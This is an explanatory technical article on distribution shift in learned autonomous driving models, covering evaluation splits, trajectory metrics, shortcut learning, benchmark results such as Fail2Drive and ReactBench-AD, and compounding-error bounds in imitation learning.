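# Distribution shift in learned driving models: measuring distance from the training data and predicting failure

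## Driving models, queries and distribution shift

A learned driving model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, such as recordings of human drivers, or from practice, such as in a simulator, rather than from rules written by engineers. Such models now forecast traffic, choose paths and, in some systems, turn camera images directly into steering commands. They often do worse on scenes unlike those in their training data. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and much of their work on it measures how far a new scene lies from the training scenes and how well that distance predicts failure.

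A scene from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark built in the driving simulator CARLA, can illustrate most of the terms used here. Trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the only sensible response is to stop and wait. The simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds. The training scenes also contain obstacles, but a car can get around every one of them.

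### What a query contains

A query is one input to a driving model. It consists of a scene and its recent history, for which the model must return a prediction, a plan or a control command. The kind of model determines whether and how the bales appear in the query.

A trajectory predictor forecasts where road users will move in the next few seconds. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) defines its query as the past positions of all observed road users, a map with the lanes and their connections, and extra information such as which road users to forecast. One dataset used in *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) pairs five seconds of history with the five seconds that followed. Bales blocking the road have no past motion, and no map shows them. A query of this form can therefore omit them, and the only sign of the blockage may be that the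 cars ahead are slowing down.

A planner chooses the vehicle's own path and speed. Some planners work from a list of objects instead of sensor data. PlanT 2.0, one of the models in *Fail2Drive*, takes exact object positions from the simulator, so camera errors cannot affect its decisions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studies a learned policy, a rule for choosing the next action. The policy receives the vehicle's own speed and goal, along with nearby vehicles and lanes, and repeatedly outputs a small change in position and heading.

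End-to-end models map sensor data to a plan or a control command. In the simplest case, such as the default set-up of *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), the query is one camera frame and the answer is a steering angle and a throttle value. Larger models take more input. UniAD uses six cameras, and TransFuser++ combines camera images with data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. In these inputs, the bales are a patch of pixels and perhaps a cluster of laser returns.

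A vision-language-action model also takes text as input. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a large vision-language model followed by a component that turns its internal representation into an action. A query to *ExploreVLA* (2026), for instance, contains the current and several past images from the front camera, a command in ordinary language and the state of the vehicle. The output includes waypoints, which are positions the vehicle should reach at set times. Distance from the training data is harder to assess for these models because their language and vision parts are pretrained on huge general datasets. A model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of hay bales even if none of its driving data shows a vehicle approaching one. Gerstenecker and colleagues allow such pretraining in their benchmark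 and acknowledge that tracing what it contained is impractical.

### Four kinds of shift

Developers often assume that training data, test data and the data a system receives on the road all come from one distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. Distribution shift is any departure from it. The standard definitions use *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer:

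- In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same.
- In concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes.
- In label shift, the mix of answers p(y) changes, while the inputs that go with a given answer, p(x|y), do not.

These definitions grew up around classification, and real driving rarely fits one of them cleanly. Sorting shifts by their cause is more practical.

Fog changes how every part of an image looks, while the streets, the cars and the rules stay the same. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pairing Cityscapes, a set of street images, with a foggy counterpart. Fog is only close to a pure covariate shift, because a careful driver slows down in it.

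The hay bales are a new kind of object in a new scenario type, but most of the image is ordinary. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses this to formally distinguish new objects, which usually alter a local part of the input, from changes of appearance, which alter all of it. An object can also be new without the required action being new, and vice versa. Bales stacked on the verge require no action, while a familiar lorry parked across both lanes requires the same unfamiliar stop.

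An empty two-lane road in Boston may look much like one in Singapore, but the correct lane is different because traffic in Singapore keeps to the left. This is a concept shift for a model that receives only the image. Wang and colleagues took a policy trained on human driving in Boston and ran it in Singapore without adaptation. It reached its goal in 42% of scenarios. Road layout also differs between the two cities, so the failures cannot all be attributed to the change in driving side.

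*TerraZero* (2026) reports a contrasting result for policies trained by self-play, in which copies of one policy practise with each other without human recordings. A policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, while a policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. *TerraZero* attributes this to the first policy having learned to follow the local lanes instead of always keeping right. The two studies differ in too many other ways to support a conclusion about training methods, but the contrast shows why the content of the query matters. If the query gives the direction of each lane, the correct answer to that query is the same in both countries, and left-hand traffic is merely an unfamiliar input.

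The remaining kind of shift comes from the model's own earlier actions. If a car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its next camera image comes from a position that human drivers in the recordings hardly ever occupied, even though the city, weather and traffic are the same as in training. Wang and colleagues write q<sub>π</sub>(τ|ξ) for the distribution of trajectories τ that a policy π produces from a starting scenario ξ when its own outputs move the vehicle. This distribution may not match the one in the recordings, and each further error can widen the difference.

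A real shift may still do little damage. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), a classifier was used to distinguish between scenarios that one version of a driving system had encountered in the same region in different weeks. It was right 53.4% of the time, a little better than guessing. According to the paper, a detectable shift of this sort need not change every performance score by a comparable amount.

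### Why a random split hides the problem

The usual way to test a learned model is to shuffle the available scenes, train on most of them and test on the rest. This guards against memorization of individual scenes, but it cannot reveal distribution shift, because shuffling makes the two portions samples of the same distribution. If one scene in a thousand contains a blocked road, about one in a thousand will in each portion. The test score doesn't measure how the model handles blocked roads if none of the available scenes contains one.

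Navarro and colleagues measured the effect on about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. With a uniform random split, the average final error of five predictors was less than 1% worse on the test scenes than on the validation scenes, which resemble the training data. They then split the same scenarios by property, holding back scenes with extreme values of, for example, safety relevance or road layout. The average error rose by 11% to 21%. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's score on in-distribution scenes and its score on shifted ones. A random split nearly eliminates this gap because it draws the test scenes from the same distribution as the training data.

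The same mistake can occur in simulation. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, prominent CARLA benchmarks test models on the same scenarios they were trained on, so a model may score well because it has memorized those scenarios.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

An open-loop test compares a model's outputs with a recorded drive, so the outputs don't affect where the vehicle goes. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the outputs move the vehicle and so determine the next query. Only a closed-loop test can expose the distribution shift that a model's own actions cause.

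Open-loop scores have a second weakness when the model under test is a planner, because they can give a safe plan and a crash the same final error. If a human driver stopped ten metres short of the bales, a plan that stops twenty metres short and a plan that runs into the bales both end ten metres from the recorded position. Closed-loop tests avoid this problem but depend on the simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe CARLA as only pseudo-realistic and do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads.

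For trajectory predictors the main open-loop scores are minADE and minFDE. The model returns K possible paths, often six, because several futures may be reasonable. Write ŷ<sub>k,t</sub> for the position on path k at time step t, y<sub>t</sub> for the recorded position and T for the last step. Then

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖ŷ<sub>k,t</sub> − y<sub>t</sub>‖

minFDE = min over k of ‖ŷ<sub>k,T</sub> − y<sub>T</sub>‖

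In this example, a car ahead brakes for the bales, and a predictor returns three paths for it. The positions below are in metres along the lane, at one-second intervals.

| Path | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 8 | 12 | 12 | | |
| A, drives on | 9 | 18 | 27 | (1 + 6 + 15)/3 = 7.33 | 15 |
| B, slows gradually | 7 | 11 | 15 | (1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.67 | 3 |
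| C, brakes early | 4 | 9 | 11 | (4 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2.67 | 1 |

The minADE is therefore 1.67 m, from path B, and the minFDE is 1 m, from path C. If a benchmark instead picked the path with the smallest final error and reported both scores for that path, the minADE would be 2.67 m. Anyone comparing published figures should therefore check which convention they use.

Both scores ignore the probability the model assigned to each path. If the model gave path A a probability of 0.9, a planner that relied on the forecast would plan for the car ahead to keep going, but neither score would change. One remedy, which Navarro and colleagues also report, is to add (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability of the best path. With p = 0.05 for path C, the score rises from 1 to about 1.90.

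Miss rate is the fraction of scenarios in which none of the K predicted paths comes within a set distance of the recorded path. For a predictor, collision rate is the fraction of scenarios in which a predicted path comes within a set distance of another road user's recorded path. Navarro and colleagues set this distance at 0.25 m.

A model can have similar displacement errors in two places but very different collision rates. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports open-loop results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, trained only on data from Boston. Its displacement error was 0.61 m in Boston, and 1.06 m and 1.08 m in two districts of Singapore, One-North and Queenstown. Its collision rate was 0.45% in One-North and 0.10% in Queenstown.

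The closed-loop results in CARLA use driving score and success rate. Driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor below 1 for each infraction. A car that finishes its route but commits one infraction with a factor of 0.6 gets 60 out of 100. Success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time and without an infraction. Definitions of success rate vary, however. Wang and colleagues define it as the probability that the vehicle comes within a set distance of its goal before time runs out, and their formula does not include infractions.

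### Rare, difficult and far

"Rare", "difficult" and "unfamiliar" describe three different properties, though people who work on driving models tend to use the words interchangeably. Distance from the training data bears directly only on how unfamiliar a situation is.

A rare scene is one that seldom occurs on the road. A difficult scene is one that a model would often get wrong even after ample training on similar scenes, because the query does not contain enough information to determine the answer. A scene is far when it differs, by a stated measure, from the scenes in a particular model's training data. The measure is usually the distance between embeddings, which are vectors that an encoder computes from each scene.

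Terminology varies across the literature. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) calls an object rare when the training data offer little support for it, which is nearly what "far" means above. The paper distinguishes rare objects from hard ones, such as a car that is almost hidden behind another and has only a few laser points on it. More data reduce the errors on rare objects but do not help with hard ones, since the information is missing from the scene itself.

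Ding and Zhao (2024), in *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, turn the same contrast into a formula for trajectory prediction. With x for the observed history and y for what followed, they score each example by

log p(x, y) − λ log p(x)

where λ is an adjustable weight. When λ is 1 the expression equals log p(y|x), so a low value marks an ordinary history with an improbable continuation. Sudden braking and cancelled lane changes come out this way. On the 5% of examples that the method picked out, prediction error reached 108.1% above the average for the dataset. Such a scene can sit in the middle of the training data, and no distance computed from its history would single it out.

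One of the deliberate splits by Navarro and colleagues shows the opposite case, in which scenes are far from the training data but easy. It kept road layouts that were mostly straight corridors with few crossings out of the training data. A simple predictor that used only the vehicle's own past motion had a final error about 5% lower on these layouts, which suggests that the scenes were no harder in themselves. The four predictors that also used the map and the other road users did 8% to 37% worse.

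The road full of hay bales belongs with the straight corridors. It is rare and far from the training data of the models in *Fail2Drive*, which had trained only with obstacles that a car could pass, but it is hardly difficult. A rule-based driving program succeeded on 95.3% of all the benchmark's shifted routes. That program reads exact positions from the simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to cover these scenarios, so its success shows that the routes are solvable but is weaker evidence of how hard they are from a camera image. Still, a closed road is unambiguous once the obstacle is in view.

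Rarity alone does not harm a model. A developer could add ten thousand simulated blocked roads to the training data, and the scene would no longer be far from that data, though it would still be as rare on real roads. A scene far from the training data can also be within the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which the developer claims safe operation. Hodge and colleagues contrast a rare European traffic sign, which a car built for Europe ought to handle, with a Chinese sign, which is outside that car's domain. Either sign may be missing from the training images.

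How far a scene is from the training data also depends on which features the comparison captures. The asphalt, lane markings and weather around the bales are all familiar, so an encoder that responds mainly to those will place the blocked road close to thousands of open ones.

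## Why unfamiliar scenario types cause sharp drops

A driving model, like an encoder, responds to some features of a scene and ignores others. Most of the models discussed here learn by imitation, which means training adjusts them to match the actions an expert took in recorded scenes. A model can learn to rely on any cue that helps it match the expert, whether or not that cue was the expert's reason for acting. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason the action is right.

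### How a cue replaces the reason

A roadworks site in CARLA consists of a large warning sign with traffic cones behind it. In the training scenes, the site is in the car's lane, and the expert changes lanes because the lane is blocked. Since the cones and the blockage occur together, a model could learn to change lanes either when the lane ahead is blocked or when it detects cones. The table below compares these two rules. It leaves out parked cars and accidents, which also block lanes in CARLA, because a model can handle them with separate rules.

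| Scene | In the training data? | Right action | Action under the cone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, lane blocked | Yes | Change lanes | Change lanes |
| No cones, lane free | Yes | Keep lane | Keep lane |
| Cones, lane free | No | Keep lane | Change lanes |
| No cones, lane blocked | No | Change lanes | Keep lane |

Training minimizes the average loss

L(π) = E<sub>(x,a)∼train</sub> [ℓ(π(x), a)]

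where x is a scene, a is the expert's action, π(x) is the model's output and ℓ measures the mismatch between the two. The two rules give different outputs only in the last two rows. If ε is the share of training scenes that fall in those rows, and ℓ<sub>max</sub> is the largest loss a single scene can cause, then

L(π<sub>cone</sub>) − L(π<sub>free road</sub>) ≤ ε · ℓ<sub>max</sub>

If no scene breaks the link between cones and blockage (ε = 0), both rules have the same loss, so the two can't be told apart from the data. Even if 10 scenes in 10,000 break the link, the cone rule is right 99.9% of the time. A test set drawn at random from the same data has about the same ε, so the shortcut goes unnoticed there too.

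Missing coverage and shortcuts are therefore closely related, because training doesn't penalise the cone rule when the data don't cover the last two rows. If missing coverage were the only cause, failure should become more likely as a scene becomes more novel overall. But a shortcut can cause complete failure in a scene almost identical to the training data, as long as the small difference removes the cue. The remedies also differ, since another ten thousand ordinary roadworks would leave ε at zero, while a few hundred sites standing harmlessly beside the road would raise it.

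### PlanT 2.0 with edited scenes

Scenes missing from the training data are easy to create for a planner whose input is a list of objects. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) built such a planner, then moved, rotated or deleted individual objects in its input to see how the planned path changed. The model had trained on about 500,000 samples from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that reads the simulator's exact state. It performed strongly on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes, with a driving score of 92.4 against 97.0 for the expert.

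When the researchers moved a roadworks site into the opposite lane, the model still planned a swerve, as if the site were in its own lane. It also swerved when the site was to the right of its path. When they deleted the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, the model planned to drive straight ahead. This behaviour matches the cone rule in the table. The design of the model's input probably encouraged the rule, because the only static objects it included during training were parts of roadworks sites.

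Another shortcut came from the expert's decisions. PDM-Lite begins to steer around an obstacle only once the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data a car that has already turned towards that lane always has a clear road. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand in four obstacle scenarios where oncoming traffic should have kept it waiting. At around 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the predicted speed jumped to normal driving speed. The training set already included scenes with small artificial shifts and rotations, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

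PlanT 2.0 also learned to anticipate events from the scenery. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the model's car, and the arrangement of parked cars is unique to that scenario. The model slowed before any parked car had moved. But when its own car was placed less than 6 metres from the parked car, it predicted that it would continue at 36 km/h. The simulator times the cut-in by the speed of the model's car, so braking early delays the cut-in, and the model's mistake can thus lead to another unfamiliar situation, because the training data contain no late cut-ins.

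Some failures are more consistent with gaps in the training data. The expert always changes lanes along much the same curve. When the researchers placed the car closer to an obstacle than usual, the model did not steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle. The data also contained only successful drives, with no examples of what to do after a collision, and in many cases the model accelerated after hitting something.

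A version of PlanT 2.0 without the map of the surrounding lanes scored 93.3 on Bench2Drive, the standard benchmark. That is slightly higher than the full model's score, but the difference is well within the variation between training runs. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the result to CARLA's limited variety, which often makes a scenario solvable without any information about the surroundings.

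Most of these experiments examined single predictions in a few chosen scenes. They show which cues the model used, but not how often relying on those cues causes a crash, or whether models that work from camera images use the same cues.

### Fail2Drive's paired routes

*Fail2Drive*, which the same three researchers published in April 2026, tests this with the cars actually driving. Its 200 routes average 219 metres and are in Town13, a CARLA map of about 100 square kilometres. They form 100 pairs, each made up of an ordinary CARLA route and a version that adds a single targeted change but keeps the same location, road geometry and traffic set-up.

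Pairing routes matters because an unfamiliar place can lower a score by itself. PlanT 2.0's normalized driving score on long CARLA validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when Town13 was left out of its training data, though the reduced data were also less varied. In *Fail2Drive*, both routes of a pair run through the same place, so any difficulty with the town affects both.

The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes in four categories:

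| Category | Examples of the change | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Roadworks in another lane, a crowd on the pavement, a picture of a child on a bus stop | Drive on as usual |
| Longitudinal control | An animal instead of a pedestrian, a partly covered stop sign, a braking car without brake lights | Slow down or stop |
| Lateral control | Unfamiliar obstacles, parked cars at odd angles, roadworks with parts missing | Steer around |
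| Behaviour | A fully blocked road, a wall, people walking in the lane, a pedestrian crossing beside roadworks | Mostly stop and wait, or follow slowly |

How closely the ordinary route matches its shifted partner varies by class. For roadworks with parts missing, the ordinary route contains the complete roadworks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the missing parts. For the blocked road, the wall and the people walking in the lane, the ordinary route contains no special event, so the comparison is between an entire new task and following an open road. A drop in those classes is still a fair measure of how the added event affects the model, but it isn't directly comparable to a drop caused by swapping one obstacle for another.

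Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models, each with three random seeds. The last row of the table gives PDMLite-F2D, their extended version of PDM-Lite, for comparison.

| Model | Input | Success, ordinary routes (%) | Success, shifted routes (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
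| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Exact simulator state | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

Across the seven learned models, success rate has an average relative fall of 22.8%, or 15.0 percentage points, from a mean of 63.0% to 48.0%. In the same runs, the average relative fall is only 8.6% for driving score, which gives partial credit to a route with an infraction, and 16.3% for the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, 2·DS·SR/(DS + SR). A quoted "drop on Fail2Drive" therefore means little unless the source names the score.

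A model with a small relative drop can still perform poorly. Orion had the smallest relative drop of the seven learned models, yet it failed on more than half of the shifted routes. TransFuser++ had twice the relative drop but the highest success rate of the seven on those routes.

One hundred routes is also a modest sample. If the routes count as independent draws, a success rate of 55% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Repeating the same routes with new seeds does little to reduce the error from the choice of routes. Pairing makes the differences more precise than the individual rates, but SimLingo's fall of 24.3 points is still much firmer evidence than UniAD's 8.7. Each scenario class has about six pairs on average, so results for individual classes are best read as showing only that a failure exists.

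### Ignoring a change and producing a new action

Gerstenecker and colleagues focused their breakdown by category on the four models that did well on ordinary routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Relative changes are erratic for weak models because their scores start so low. For example, UniAD's score for steering around obstacles rose by 84.2% under the shift, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

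For the four strong models, the harmonic mean fell by an average of 53.6% in the behaviour category, 33.6% in lateral control and 7.2% in longitudinal control. Averaging their published changes for robustness gives a fall of 4.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 22.8%, which is for success rate.

The small drop in robustness scenarios is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because these models tend to follow the lane when a scene is unfamiliar, and that is the right response in every robustness scenario. A model that ignored every unknown object would do very well in these scenarios but crash where the road is blocked. The scores also don't reflect overreaction unless it leads to an infraction or a failed route. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on average when irrelevant objects were present, and PlanT 2.0 made a large evasive manoeuvre around a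 mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path.

The longitudinal results are better evidence of generalization, because driving on would be wrong in these scenarios. Models often braked for animals they had never encountered in CARLA, especially deer and zebras, whose long legs somewhat resemble a person's. They were more likely to miss pigs and crocodiles. Covering parts of a stop sign made no difference to three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognized the signs, but its stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of these scenarios because it stopped too far from the line.

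Braking may transfer better than steering because the training data contain more varied reasons for it. Cars in CARLA brake for pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and other vehicles, so braking isn't tied to a single cue. Only a few scenario types require steering around something. This explanation is inferred from the make-up of the data, and *Fail2Drive* did not test it separately, but the steering results fit it. With unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, scores on the shifted routes were 11.4 for HiP-AD, 11.7 for PlanT 2.0, 11.9 for SimLingo and 22.8 for TransFuser++. Many of these obstacles came from the same collection of 3D objects as CARLA's usual ones, so an unfamiliar graphics style can't be the main cause of the low scores.

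The roadworks scenarios show that models rely on different shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed, even though the warning sign still stood in its path and the model received the sign's exact position. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and fell from 33.2 to 0 when it was missing. SimLingo fell from 75.7 to 56.1 in the same test. Developers therefore cannot expect one list of dangerous changes to hold for every model. These results are also a problem for any distance measure that compares whole scenes, because removing a few cones changes little of the scene but can cause total failure.

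In the behaviour category, the model has to use a familiar action in a situation where the expert never used it. All four models can stop, since they do so at traffic lights, but their training didn't include stopping for an obstacle and waiting until it goes away. On the fully blocked road, PlanT 2.0's score fell the most, by 69.5%, and TransFuser++'s fell the least, by 26.7%. In later runs reported in *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a paper on further training of driving models, SimLingo often kept its speed and drove into the vehicle across the road.

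Results were worse with the wall, where all four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0. On four of the five routes, the wall displayed a full-size picture of a road, and SimLingo planned its path along the road in the picture. The picture cannot be the only cause of the failures, because scores were also zero on the fifth route, and a printed picture would not make the LiDAR in TransFuser++ detect an open road.

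Responding to people walking in the lane is closer to ordinary driving, since the car can follow them as it would a slow vehicle. SimLingo still fell from 98.5 to 19.7 and collided in 87% of cases. It slowed down, but it often described a car or cyclist that was not there, and it hit the pedestrians when they paused. The training data has many examples of cars following other cars but none of people walking ahead in the lane.

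### Perception failure and planning failure

A driving model can crash into an obstacle because perception failed, so that its internal representation of the scene omits the obstacle or gets it wrong. It can also crash because planning failed, so that the representation includes the obstacle but the model chooses an unsuitable path or speed. Better sensors or a better object detector will not fix a planning failure.

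PlanT 2.0 is the clearest case of failure without sensor error because its input was exact, yet it had the largest relative fall in success rate of the seven models. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path but still predicted driving at full speed. Conversely, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often wrongly assigned the standard CARLA orientation to cars parked at unusual angles, but sometimes still steered past them safely.

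TransFuser++ also failed to perceive some unfamiliar obstacles. It drew no bounding boxes around them, even though they were clearly visible in its LiDAR data. Adding a sensor therefore helps only if the model has learned to use its data to detect that kind of object.

However, bounding boxes are imperfect evidence about an end-to-end model because they usually come from an extra output that the planner need not use. A box shows only that information about the obstacle is available somewhere inside the model, and the planner may still have had that information when no box appears.

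### From simulated templates to real scenes

CARLA may explain much of the size of the drops in *Fail2Drive*. The simulator has few object models, its scenarios follow a small set of templates, and the expert solves each of them in nearly the same way. Recordings of real traffic contain more varied roadworks and drivers, which should make some shortcuts less reliable during training, so a model should be less likely to learn them. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that some of PlanT 2.0's failures may be specific to CARLA or to PDM-Lite.

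*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used real images, and its results suggest that the problem extends beyond one simulator. The study inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path. It changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, in every camera view and past frame that should contain it. A standard object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. The study then compared each model's plans for the original and edited scenes, scoring both against the inserted object.

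The objects in this test are ordinary, but the training data rarely contain the hard braking required when an object is so close, so the test comes close to isolating an unpractised action. It covered four vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which build on a pretrained video generator instead of a language model. For the four models trained on NAVSIM, a dataset of real drives, seeing a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead raised the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points. In 34.9% of cases with a crossing pedestrian, one model, AutoVLA, moved its plan by less than 5 centimetres on average.

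Alpamayo 1.5, tested on the type of data it had trained on, reacted much more strongly. Its share of safe plans rose by 35.7 points for the standing pedestrian, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. This model and its successor, Alpamayo 2, write a short explanation before they plan, so recognition can be assessed separately from action. For the vast majority of inserted pedestrians, the explanation mentioned the person and the need to slow or stop, but most plans did not brake enough. Both models recognized standing pedestrians in the lane at similar rates, 60% and 56%. Towards the end of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 13.0 km/h slower than in the original scene, and Alpamayo 2 only 7.7 km/h slower.

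Theodoridis and colleagues also swapped the explanations between the original and edited scenes. Seeing the object improved safety more than an explanation that mentioned it, and both models still collided in most cases even when explicitly instructed to stop at once. A correct description of a hazard is therefore poor evidence that a model will avoid it.

The models failed on inserted cars partly because they often didn't recognize that the cars were stationary. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5's most common decision was to keep its distance, as it would behind moving traffic. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training had taught the models to treat a vehicle ahead as moving. *Fail2Drive* reports a similar case. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the model's right of way, and SimLingo and PlanT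 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car did so than when an emergency vehicle did.

Training that improves ordinary driving can weaken such reactions. ReCogDrive, another of the six models, has a public version from each of its three training stages. Its score on ordinary NAVSIM scenes rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. At speeds below 20 km/h, showing the model a stationary car two seconds ahead increased its share of safe plans by 10.4 points after the first stage, but only 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. The first two versions also differ in the component that produces the plan, so training alone may not explain the first drop. Still, the pattern is what one would expect when emergencies make up a tiny share of the data and ignoring them has almost no effect on the training objective.

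These results are limited because the test is open-loop, so a car that would have reacted a moment later gets no credit, and because the inserted objects are not fully photorealistic. In the scenes with the least warning, even full braking could not always prevent a collision, but excluding the unavoidable cases barely changed the results.

### Later scores on Fail2Drive

Models published or tested since the original seven do better on the shifted routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for five of them. The BLUE model is SimLingo plus a small component that controls when the model generates text.

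| Model | Success, ordinary routes (%) | Success, shifted routes (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | −17.2 |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | −17.6 |
| BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | −29.8 |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | −24.3 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | −21.1 |

These five models do better than the original seven on both familiar and unfamiliar routes, and the best success rate on shifted routes has risen from 61.1% to 75.0%. But their average relative fall is 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.8% for the original seven. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but BridgeDrive's 95.0% on ordinary routes would greatly overstate how well it handles new scenario types. The extra failures are largely crashes. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which adds a supervising program to existing models, reports that without it the models collide more often on the shifted routes.

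Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, report much higher success rates for models combined with a separate program of driving skills and checks. The program raised BridgeDrive's average success rate over ordinary and shifted routes from 85.0% to 96.5%. That average does not show the gap between the two kinds of route, and the researchers had revised the program using *Fail2Drive* routes, so many of the scenarios were no longer new. A version they froze before those revisions gives a cleaner estimate. It raised SimLingo's average from 67.2% to 80.0%, while the revised version raised it to 92.0%.

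## Why unfamiliar sequences and combinations cause errors to grow

Most failures in *Fail2Drive* and *ReactBench-AD* have a visible cause in a single scene, such as missing cones or a pedestrian in the lane. For other failures, someone checking the frames one by one might find nothing unusual. For example, a car can enter a junction pointing a few degrees the wrong way, a model can receive familiar images at an unfamiliar rate, or two common traffic situations can coincide for the first time.

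### How one error leads to the next

Imitation learning usually trains a model to predict the expert's action in each scene separately. On the road, however, a small steering error moves the car to a position for which the model has seen fewer training examples, so another error is more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error from this compounding can grow with the square of the length of the task.

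To derive the bound, divide a drive into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for being off the road. Let ε<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's at step t of the expert's own drives, and let ε be the average of ε<sub>t</sub> over the drive. Until its first mistake, the model does what the expert would have done, so it meets the same states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε<sub>t</sub>. The worst that can follow is a cost of 1 on that step and every later one. With J(π) for the model's expected total cost and J(π\*) for the expert's,

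J(π) − J(π\*) ≤ Σ<sub>t</sub> ε<sub>t</sub> (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ<sub>t</sub> ε<sub>t</sub> = T²ε

If ε = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second), the chance of at least one mistake is at most 10%. A mistake can add at most 100 to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 10.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, derived a different bound for a model whose error rate is ε on the states that it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Start with the expert driving all T steps, then let the model drive the first step, the first two steps, and so on. Each extra step adds at most u times the probability that the model errs on it. Summing over the drive gives

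J(π) − J(π\*) ≤ uTε

With u = 1, the same numbers give a bound of 0.1 instead of 10, but u depends on the task. If the expert needs five steps at full cost to bring the car back into its lane, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. If one mistake can send the car over a cliff at the start of the drive, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

The two bounds also define ε over different states. A model that errs on one in a thousand of the expert's states may err far more often on the states it reaches when driving, so the comparison between 10 and 0.1 doesn't predict how much any training method will help. It does show that an error rate from recorded drives guarantees much less than the same rate from the model's own drives.

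The bound describes the worst case, and a car that steers back after a mistake accumulates much less error. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the error comes close to the bound. In that example, a program predicts a sequence, using its previous output to choose the next one. The formula for its expected number of mistakes matches a process in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels it. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes. A test that supplied the correct previous output each time would suggest 0.1.

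Later theory has also weakened the case for quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the total error of imitation from recordings alone grows no faster than linearly with T if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the model uses one policy for all time steps, training uses the logarithmic loss, and the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. The last condition is hard to meet in driving, because a camera-based model cannot always reproduce an expert such as PDM-Lite, which reads the simulator's exact state. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive training to help in practice.

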